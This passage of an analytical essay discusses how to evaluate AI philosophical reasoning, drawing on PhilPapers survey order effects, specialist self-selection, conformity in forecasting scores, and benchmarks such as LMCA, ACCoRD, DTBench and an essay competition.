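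In a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared hundreds of people with graduate degrees in philosophy with academics from other fields. They again used trolley cases, and added a puzzle about a deadly disease whose options can be described as lives saved or as deaths. The order of the cases and the wording of the options affected philosophers as much as the other academics. Making participants wait before answering and encouraging them to think about other versions of the case didn't reduce these effects. The effects were no smaller among people who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue or were experts on it.

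The 2020 survey shows how large the effect of question order can be. Among philosophers who took a side, 89.2% of those who saw the trolley question first would divert the trolley, compared with 77.5% of those who saw the footbridge case first. (Bourget and Chalmers's summary table reverses the two orders, but their text and breakdown by answer support this reading.) The difference came almost entirely from people who wouldn't push the man off the footbridge. In that group, 83.6% would divert the trolley if that question came first and 67.1% if it came second. After refusing to kill one person to save five, some of them seem to have applied the same rule to the trolley.

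This could explain the apparent change of mind since 2009. The 2009 survey had no footbridge question, and 89.9% of those who took a side would have diverted the trolley. That is almost the same as the figure for philosophers who saw the trolley question first in 2020. The comparison is rough because the 2020 figures by question order cover a broader group of philosophers.

A gap of 11.7 points means that at least 11.7% of these philosophers would have answered differently in the other order, and for each of them at least one of the two answers is wrong. When the order varies between respondents, as it did in 2020, some of these errors cancel out. If nearly every philosopher first read the cases in the same order in a textbook, the errors wouldn't cancel out, and the profession would have the kind of shared error that undermines Condorcet's result.

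Still, the trolley cases seem unusual. Bourget and Chalmers tested nine other pairs of related questions that they thought were likely to show order effects, and found no significant effect after correcting for the number of tests. They then checked all 9,900 ordered pairs against a strict threshold and found two significant results, including the trolley effect. Chance alone would have produced about one. However, a typical main question had around 1,500 answers, so an order effect of five points would usually have been too small to pass that threshold.

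*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, describes how the debate over philosophers' expertise developed. Nearly all the early experiments on how irrelevant factors influence judgments used people without philosophical training. Defenders of traditional methods replied that trained philosophers might be immune, and that the critics had to prove otherwise. Schwitzgebel and Cushman provided much of that proof for moral cases, and later work confirmed their findings.

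Defenders of philosophers' expertise can still claim that it lies in analysing arguments, not in first reactions to cases. That is plausible, and none of these experiments tested it by asking participants to find a flaw in an argument. But philosophers use reactions to cases as premises, so even skilful analysis can start from a verdict that depended on the order of the questions.

### Why most philosophers of religion are theists

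If philosophers as a whole are an uncertain guide, specialists might be a better one, since they know the most about the question. One of the two biggest differences between specialists and everyone else is over God. In 2020, 77.8% of philosophers of religion who took a side accepted theism, compared with 17.0% of other philosophers. (This is a real gap, though language models exaggerate it when they simulate philosophers.)

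Philosophers of religion are more likely than other philosophers to believe in God. One possible explanation is expertise. They know the best versions of the arguments for God's existence, while most of their colleagues dismissed the topic as students and never returned to it. Another is self-selection. People who believe in God are more likely to devote a career to the subject, and an atheist who thinks the arguments fail has a good reason to work on something else.

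If studying philosophy of religion changed nobody's mind, theists would have to be about 17 times as likely as other philosophers to specialise in it. That is a big difference, but not a surprising one, since the field matters so much more to believers. If study instead produced the whole gap in theism between specialists and other philosophers, about 73% of the non-theists who entered the field would have to become theists, with nobody moving the other way. Conversion on that scale would be astonishing, given that the share of theists among people who answered both surveys went from 10.1% to 10.7%. Self-selection must therefore explain most of the gap, though study could still contribute.

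To find out how much self-selection explains the theist majority among philosophers of religion, researchers could record philosophy students' religious views before they choose a field and again ten years later. If future philosophers of religion were already mostly theists at the start, that would support self-selection. If they moved towards theism more than equally religious students who chose other fields, specialising probably had some effect. Researchers would also have to track people who left the field, since a theist majority can arise because disillusioned specialists quit. Philosophers who taught the subject only because their department needed someone would be especially informative, because they didn't choose it. Even a clear shift towards theism might come from the influence of religious colleagues rather than the arguments, so researchers should also ask participants what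 changed their minds.

Bourget and Chalmers say that specialist opinion may deserve extra weight where the specialism shapes the view, but that their data don't show whether the specialism or the view came first. It can also be unclear which specialists to defer to. Among philosophers of religion who took a side, 73.7% chose design as the explanation for why the universe's physical constants permit life, compared with 12.5% of others. But philosophers of physics have a fair claim to expertise on that question too. Bensinger's commentary on the survey, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, breaks the results down by field, and only 13% of the 16 philosophers of physical science it lists chose design.

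### Critics who think the specialists are wrong

Self-selection is a less convincing explanation for decision theorists' views on Newcomb's problem, because hardly anyone has a view on it before studying philosophy. Of the 48 decision theorists who answered in 2020, 73% would take both boxes and 21% would take one. Among philosophers in general, 39% would take both and 31% would take one. If specialist opinion is good evidence on any philosophical question, Newcomb's problem looks like a promising case.

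Bensinger thinks these specialists are "astonishingly wrong". He judges a choice by how much people win when they make it. In the usual version of the problem, the closed box contains $1,000,000 or nothing and the other box contains $1,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000. Two-boxers reply that the predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, so taking both yields $1,000 more either way. They say the predictor is rewarding people for being irrational.

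He also ranks fields of philosophy by how few of their members are theists or accept the A-theory of time, on which the present is objectively special. He rejects both views and treats support for them as a sign of poor reasoning. This method is circular because it rates experts by whether they agree with the assessor, and an assessor who already knows the answers doesn't need to defer to experts.

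The ranking also raises a difficulty for his own position. Decision theorists do very well on the A-theory question, and he likes their answers about personal identity and consciousness, but he admits he is puzzled that they disagree with him about Newcomb's problem. By his own standard they reason well, so he should be less confident that they have made an obvious mistake on the subject they know best.

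One commenter defended the philosophers who accept the A-theory. Bensinger had suggested that they must be ignorant of special relativity, which has no universal present moment. The commenter said that philosophers of time know this objection well and have published replies to it, which Bensinger said he hadn't read. When only one side has studied the other's arguments, an outsider has some reason to trust that side more. Bensinger answered that he had seen enough metaphysics to expect many badly supported views in the field, so the existence of published replies didn't persuade him. The commenter responded that a metaphysician could dismiss physicists who write about philosophy in the same way.

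The commenter's argument is stronger than Bensinger's, but people can know an objection well and still judge it unfairly. People with myside bias can read every argument against their view and become more confident in it. Bensinger's case would be stronger if he dropped the charge of ignorance. Decision theorists have all heard that one-boxers end up richer, so he has to claim that they misjudge an argument they know thoroughly. That is possible, but he may be misjudging the argument himself.

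## Whether the test rewards conformity

Suppose that 62% of philosophers accept some view, 38% reject it, and the view is false. One forecaster accepts it along with the majority, while another has found a flaw in the majority's reasoning. If both know how the profession divides, both forecast 62/38 and get a perfect score. A third forecaster has found the same flaw but assumes that many other philosophers must have noticed it too, so she forecasts 45/55. Her divergence from the result is

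0.62 × ln(0.62/0.45) + 0.38 × ln(0.38/0.55) ≈ 0.06 nats

She comes last even though she is right about the philosophy. All three scores would have been unchanged if the view had been true, because its truth doesn't enter into the calculation. A proper scoring rule can't fix this, since it rewards people for reporting the split they expect to find.

A system gets no credit on this test for an insight that the profession lacks. According to the usual history, most philosophers before 1963 thought that knowledge was justified true belief. Then Edmund Gettier published two short counterexamples. A system that had thought of them in 1962 would have made one of the best-known discoveries in modern philosophy, but the discovery would not have helped it predict philosophers' opinions that year.

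Asking for forecasts of future opinion would help a little, because good objections may eventually spread, but opinion moves slowly. If support for the false view fell by 7.5 points, the biggest swing between the two PhilPapers surveys, a forecaster who predicted the whole fall would score only about 0.01 nats better than one who predicted no change.

The test penalises people on either side for assuming that others think as they do, so it does not simply favour those who agree with the majority. A believer who overestimated her side's support by the same 17 points, and forecast 79/21, would lose about 0.08 nats, slightly more than the dissenter lost.

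### Predicting a view without holding it

The main reply to the objection is that one can predict an opinion without endorsing it. Lecturers make this distinction when they explain why many of their colleagues hold a view that they themselves reject.

When the test is used only for evaluation, it doesn't push a model toward conformity, because scoring a model doesn't change it. A model can predict that philosophers will split 62/38 on a question and still argue for the minority view. The score measures how well the model knows what philosophers think, not the quality of its own views. Independent thinking doesn't raise or lower the score, as long as the model keeps its own opinion out of the forecast.

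That is hard to do on new questions. Suppose a forecaster starts out considering every possible split of opinion equally likely, and her only evidence is her own opinion. If she treats herself as one philosopher picked at random, she should forecast a split of two to one in favour of her own side. The penalty for this forecast is 0.005 nats when 62% of philosophers agree with her and 0.17 nats when only 38% do. The procedure is sensible in both cases, but it works well only for people with typical opinions.

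A developer who keeps whichever version of a model forecasts best may unintentionally favour typical opinions. If several versions use their own reactions to unfamiliar arguments to predict what philosophers will think, the version whose reactions are closest to the typical philosopher's will forecast best, even if another version judges the arguments correctly more often. A model that had learned how its reactions differ from other people's could correct for the difference, but it would need some other evidence about what philosophers think.

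The reply hardly applies to rated arguments. In LMCA, the model gives only one set of ratings per critique, so it cannot predict a low rating while giving a high one itself. The team's announcement, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, describes optimising prompts so that models rate critiques "accurately (i.e., similarly to the human raters)". That is a reasonable working definition for a benchmark. But training a model on those ratings changes what it tells someone who wants to know whether an argument is any good, because the model also learns any mistakes the raters share, such as missing the point of a critique.

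Cooper and colleagues built their benchmarks partly to help improve models' conceptual reasoning, so a reward for conformity could affect how models are trained. A model that evaluates arguments less reliably than the experts will probably improve by becoming more like them, and that seems to describe most models so far. But training a model to agree with experts does harm when it leads the model to drop a correct idea that they have missed, because anyone hoping for philosophical progress from AI wants it to produce such ideas.

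Developers could keep the two tasks apart by asking the model separately to predict how experts would rate a critique and to give its own rating, then training it only on the prediction. The training might still change the model's own ratings, but developers could check this by comparing those ratings before and after.

Users may also mistake a forecast of philosophers' opinions for the model's own judgment. A student who asks whether free will is compatible with determinism, and reads that 59% of philosophers think so, could easily conclude that the model has weighed the arguments and found compatibilism slightly better. But the percentage is only an estimate of how many philosophers hold that view. It is at best indirect evidence of what the arguments show, and she can't learn from it which objection the other 41% find convincing or whether they have a view at all.

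### What models answer for themselves

If models always adopted the majority's opinion, the distinction between predicting an opinion and endorsing it would make little practical difference. People have put the PhilPapers questions to models several times, and the results roughly indicate whether models do adopt the majority's opinion.

In December 2022, Smirnov gave the 30 questions from the first survey to four OpenAI models of the GPT-3 era. *What does AI believe in?* reports that the strongest model's answers matched the philosophers' on 53% of the questions, or on 90% if an undecided answer from either side counts as a match. The 90% means very little, because a model that was undecided on every question would score 100%. The 53%, or 16 questions, is also generous. Smirnov lists only ten questions on which the model shared the philosophers' view, and three on which it clearly disagreed.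 The other six matches were presumably questions on which neither side had a definite answer. So when both sides took a position, the model agreed with the philosophers about ten times out of thirteen.

The three disagreements don't look much like independent thinking. One was about philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures physically identical to us but without consciousness, and Smirnov suspects that the model didn't understand what they were. On aesthetic value, the model chose "subjective", a minority view that professors in the metasurvey had thought was the majority view. The model may have picked up the same false impression, or it may have repeated what most people outside philosophy say about beauty.

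David Freeborn gave the 2020 survey to a range of more recent models. He found that they often agreed with one another where philosophers are divided, and Northeastern University quotes his conclusion that they "tend to compress the disagreement space". He had expected more variety from companies that market their models as ideologically different. The models departed from philosophers on some topics, favouring vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat, for instance, and reasons over value on a question about normative concepts. He also noticed that their answers resembled the views of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, and of a related community that stresses reasoning with probabilities.

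These models evidently don't just repeat the majority view among philosophers. But if several models depart from it in the same direction, they may be conforming to a different group. Freeborn suggests that their training data and their developers' standing instructions may explain this.

It is also hard to tell whether such answers are the model's own. Smirnov asked which position was "more persuasive", and a model could answer by reporting which one most people find persuasive. The forum post *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* asked five systems how they would answer the questions "if you had opinions on them", which comes close to asking them to play a part. Freeborn warns against calling the answers beliefs, since models often simulate a character and may change their answers under pressure.

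A more useful experiment would ask the same model for its own answers and for a forecast of the philosophers' answers. If its forecasts were equally accurate whether it agreed or disagreed with the majority, it would be distinguishing its own views from the philosophers', and the reply to the conformity objection would hold for that model. Larger errors on the questions where it disagreed would suggest that it projects its own views onto philosophers. In that case, choosing models by their forecasting scores would tend to exclude those that dissent.

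Smirnov asks whether a model's agreement with the average philosopher supports the average view. As Smirnov mentions, the average view has already influenced the texts the model learned from. This answers the argument that the agreement is evidence because the model has drawn on so many texts by so many people. If a model's answer favours compatibilism because those texts do, that answer would have been the same whether or not compatibilism is true. It then adds nothing to the survey results.

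### If there is no independent truth to find

The 62/38 example assumes that a view can be false regardless of how people would judge it. Carlsmith thinks this may be wrong about a substantial part of philosophy, especially ethics. For example, people have moral practices that work in familiar cases, and they could extend them in more than one way to the question of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no fact about which extension is correct. Carlsmith points out that we might still care a great deal about extending our practices by a particular method, "because it is, in some sense, 'ours'", even if we can't say exactly what that method is.

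This is why he calls the philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection "human-like" rather than "correct". Different rational beings might do ethics differently without any of them making a mistake. Teaching ethics to an AI might therefore be more like raising it in a culture than like teaching it physics.

If Carlsmith is right, a system that can model human philosophical judgement is much closer to what we want. Once it can predict how thoughtful people would extend the concept of manipulation to a strange new case, there may be nothing more to discover about that case. The conformity objection would then be weakest in ethics but still strong elsewhere. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog observes that facts about our attitudes don't settle whether God exists or which theory of time is true.

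Even in ethics, though, a survey records what philosophers think now, whereas Carlsmith's standard is what people would think on reflection. He describes reflection as going back and forth between general principles and intuitions about cases, revising either until the two fit together. He gives the example of someone who thinks that eating meat is fine and later decides that it is wrong. A survey taken before she changed her mind would count her first opinion. Comparing the models' preference for vegetarianism with current opinion can't show whether it matches what many people would conclude after more thought or just comes from the online text the models were trained on.

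Carlsmith also allows that people may reflect on their values in different ways and reach different conclusions, so someone has to decide whose reflection counts. Professional philosophers who publish in English are an odd choice for representing humanity, though a better one for finding people with practice at reflecting.

LMCA includes ratings from before and after the raters' discussions, which offers one way to get closer to reflective opinion. If a model that had no access to the discussions matched the later ratings better than the earlier ones, it would have anticipated what the raters thought after hearing one another's objections. Eight hours of argument among colleagues is still far from ideal reflection, and people sometimes give way because they are tired or outnumbered. But the later ratings are a more relevant target than first impressions.

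Carlsmith's argument also suggests testing different material. He is more interested in examples of someone extending a concept or principle to a real case than in the broad theoretical arguments of most academic papers. The main PhilPapers questions are theoretical too. A model could forecast opinion on free will and moral realism perfectly without being able to predict which sales techniques people would call manipulative after some thought.

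### The case against predicting verdicts

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about tests of AI moral judgement in *Discerning What Matters*. They argue that many such tests conflate predicting people's moral verdicts with reasoning well about morality. Some of these tests take their correct answers from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour.

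They compare this with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying a number always makes it bigger, so it wouldn't be good at mathematics. They make the same criticism of Delphi, an earlier AI system that modelled ordinary people's moral intuitions. They also cite experiments in which language models scored above humans on ethics datasets, but the experimenters could reverse the models' verdicts by rewording a case without changing anything morally important.

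The comparison with mathematics is strongest when the test is to predict the general public's answers. A system that perfectly predicted professional mathematicians' answers would nearly always be right. So how much the comparison undermines tests based on philosophers' opinions depends on how reliable philosophers are, and the evidence on that is inconclusive. The rewording experiments raise a different problem. If the new wording wouldn't have changed people's verdicts, it wouldn't have changed a perfect predictor's answers either, so the models whose answers changed were also worse at prediction than their scores suggested. That is a reason to make prediction tests harder by including reworded and unfamiliar cases.

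Kilov and colleagues propose an alternative with five tasks. The model has to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation, assess how much each one matters, explain why it matters, reach an overall judgement, and identify any further information it needs. In the first experiment, six models and a group of ordinary people did these tasks for 12 cases from published datasets. The second experiment used 12 unpublished cases that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant detail, and added professional philosophers as participants. About 590 people in each experiment then compared pairs of answers without being told which came from a model.

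Here is how often assessors would prefer each respondent's answer to an ordinary person's on the first task, calculated from the paper's estimates:

| Respondent | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
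| Philosophers | Not included | No clear difference |

Kilov and colleagues conclude that tidy cases make the models look more capable than they are, because the writer has already selected the facts that matter. This is plausible, but several things changed between the experiments. The models might have seen the published cases in training, and the first set of assessors was mostly in North America while the second was mostly in Britain. The models are also old now. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that with better prompting, even some smaller models do well on the four abilities it defines as part of moral reasoning.

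The five tasks reveal more about a model's reasoning than a verdict alone does, but the scores still come from people's opinions, because an answer counts as better if members of the public prefer it. In the second experiment, an average of 73% of the assessors who saw the same pair of answers chose the more popular one. Agreement was weaker than that figure suggests, because random choices by eight or nine assessors per pair would produce about 64%.

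The philosophers' answers did no better than ordinary people's on any of the five tasks. Philosophical training may not help much with everyday dilemmas, or the philosophers may have drawn useful distinctions that the assessors didn't notice or care about. The experiment can't separate these explanations because its only standard of good moral reasoning is the assessors' preferences. Having a panel of philosophers judge the same answers would show whether the two groups value different things, but it wouldn't show which group is right.

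### Scoring consistency

ACCoRD, the consistency benchmark in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, doesn't use expert opinions about the questions themselves. The testers put related questions to separate copies of a model, so no copy can adjust its probability to fit another's. Some items test whether the model's preferences are consistent. The full set has close to 14,000 model-generated items of 18 types, but only the 567 that Cooper and colleagues checked and approved count towards the index.

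A consistent dissenter can do as well on ACCoRD as a consistent follower of the majority. The benchmark also measures something that forecasting scores are likely to miss. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent* (2025) found that undesirable behaviour in how models handle probabilities was only weakly related to their calibration, which is whether about 70% of the things they call 70% likely turn out to be true.

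Consistency checks can expose a model that simply adopts the majority's preference between each pair of theories. Suppose three equal groups of philosophers rank three theories. The first group prefers A to B to C, the second prefers B to C to A, and the third prefers C to A to B. Two-thirds of the philosophers then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The model's preferences would be circular, even though each philosopher's are consistent.

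A slightly subtler form of conformity would pass the test. A model could give every claim a probability equal to the share of philosophers who accept it. If each philosopher is consistent and answers every question, anyone who accepts two claims together also accepts the first alone, so the share accepting both can't exceed the share accepting the first. More generally, averaging the opinions of consistent people this way always produces consistent probabilities. The model could therefore get a perfect score on the probability questions without considering any arguments.

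Bentham's Bulldog also worries that careful reflection might only make an AI's views more coherent, so an AI that started from the wrong place would still be wrong. Cooper and colleagues make the modest claim for ACCoRD that inconsistent answers to a set of questions are a good sign that one shouldn't trust the model's reasoning about those questions by default.

### Decision problems with right answers

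DTBench tests reasoning about a part of philosophy where some questions have right answers. It covers situations like Newcomb's problem, in which one agent's choice is evidence about what another agent has done or will do. Epoch AI reports that 407 of the benchmark's 537 multiple-choice questions have objectively correct answers. The other 130 ask about the model's attitudes, such as whether it would take one box or two, and don't count towards its score.

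To see how the two kinds of question differ, suppose that you and an exact copy of you must each decide whether to pay $1 so that the other receives $3. Decision theorists disagree about whether you should pay. But they can agree that if the two of you are certain to choose alike, you will each be $2 better off if you both pay than if neither does. They can also agree that evidential decision theory, on which you should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome, implies that you should pay. A model can answer such questions correctly whatever answer it gives to Newcomb's problem, and following the majority of philosophers wouldn't help it.

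Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and Emery Cooper checked all of them independently. The answers therefore depend on two colleagues, but in most cases another expert should be able to work them out and find any mistakes. An expert can't derive or check a rating of 0.35 in this way.

DTBench's main limitation is that it leaves out the contested question of which theory to follow. Knowing what each theory recommends is necessary for a good opinion on that question, but not sufficient. Most of philosophy also has far fewer questions like the ones DTBench asks. And now that Anthropic's Fable 5 answers 98% of the questions correctly, the benchmark can no longer separate the best models.

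Carl Shulman's proposal, which Bentham's Bulldog describes, would use checkable questions to choose which AI system to ask about philosophy. Developers would build several highly capable systems that reason in different ways. Some might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, for example, and others to simplicity. The developers would then put the philosophical questions to whichever system did best in mathematics, science and forecasting. Nobody's opinion about philosophy would affect the choice, but the method assumes that good reasoning in science is also good reasoning in ethics. Bentham's Bulldog considers the plan arguably the most promising one available, but admits that it could fail if getting ethics right depends on starting with the right intuitions.

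### Judging whole essays

Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley are running an AI Philosophy Competition, which is closer to how philosophers assess each other. Forethought is funding the competition, which is for original essays written mainly by AI. Each entrant can submit up to three essays, along with a report on how they produced them. The judges are philosophers, including David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Kenny Easwaran. Entries close on 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January.

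Unlike a survey forecast, an essay can win by making a new point. Philosophers often admire papers whose conclusions they reject, so a good argument for an unpopular view has a real chance of winning. Bentham's Bulldog recommends that human assessors of AI philosophy grade the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agree with the conclusion. They can't ignore the conclusion entirely, because an argument for an absurd conclusion probably contains a mistake.

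The competition still depends on expert taste, because the judges have to recognise an original idea as a good one. An argument too far from what they are used to may look confused. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026), a post on a widely read philosophy blog, calls the panel good but skewed towards fairly technical areas, where one might expect language models to do better. A win for an essay in formal epistemology, the mathematical study of belief and evidence, would be little evidence of whether AI can write well about Hegel or political freedom.

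It will also be hard to tell how much of a winning essay's quality comes from the AI. The rules allow some human guidance, and someone with good philosophical judgement could generate five hundred essays and submit the best three. The reports on methods should show some of this human input. To judge the models themselves, the organisers would need to fix the number of attempts and have a program choose the entry. Mixing in unlabelled essays by human philosophers would also give the judges a standard of comparison, and publishing each judge's marks separately would show how often they disagreed.
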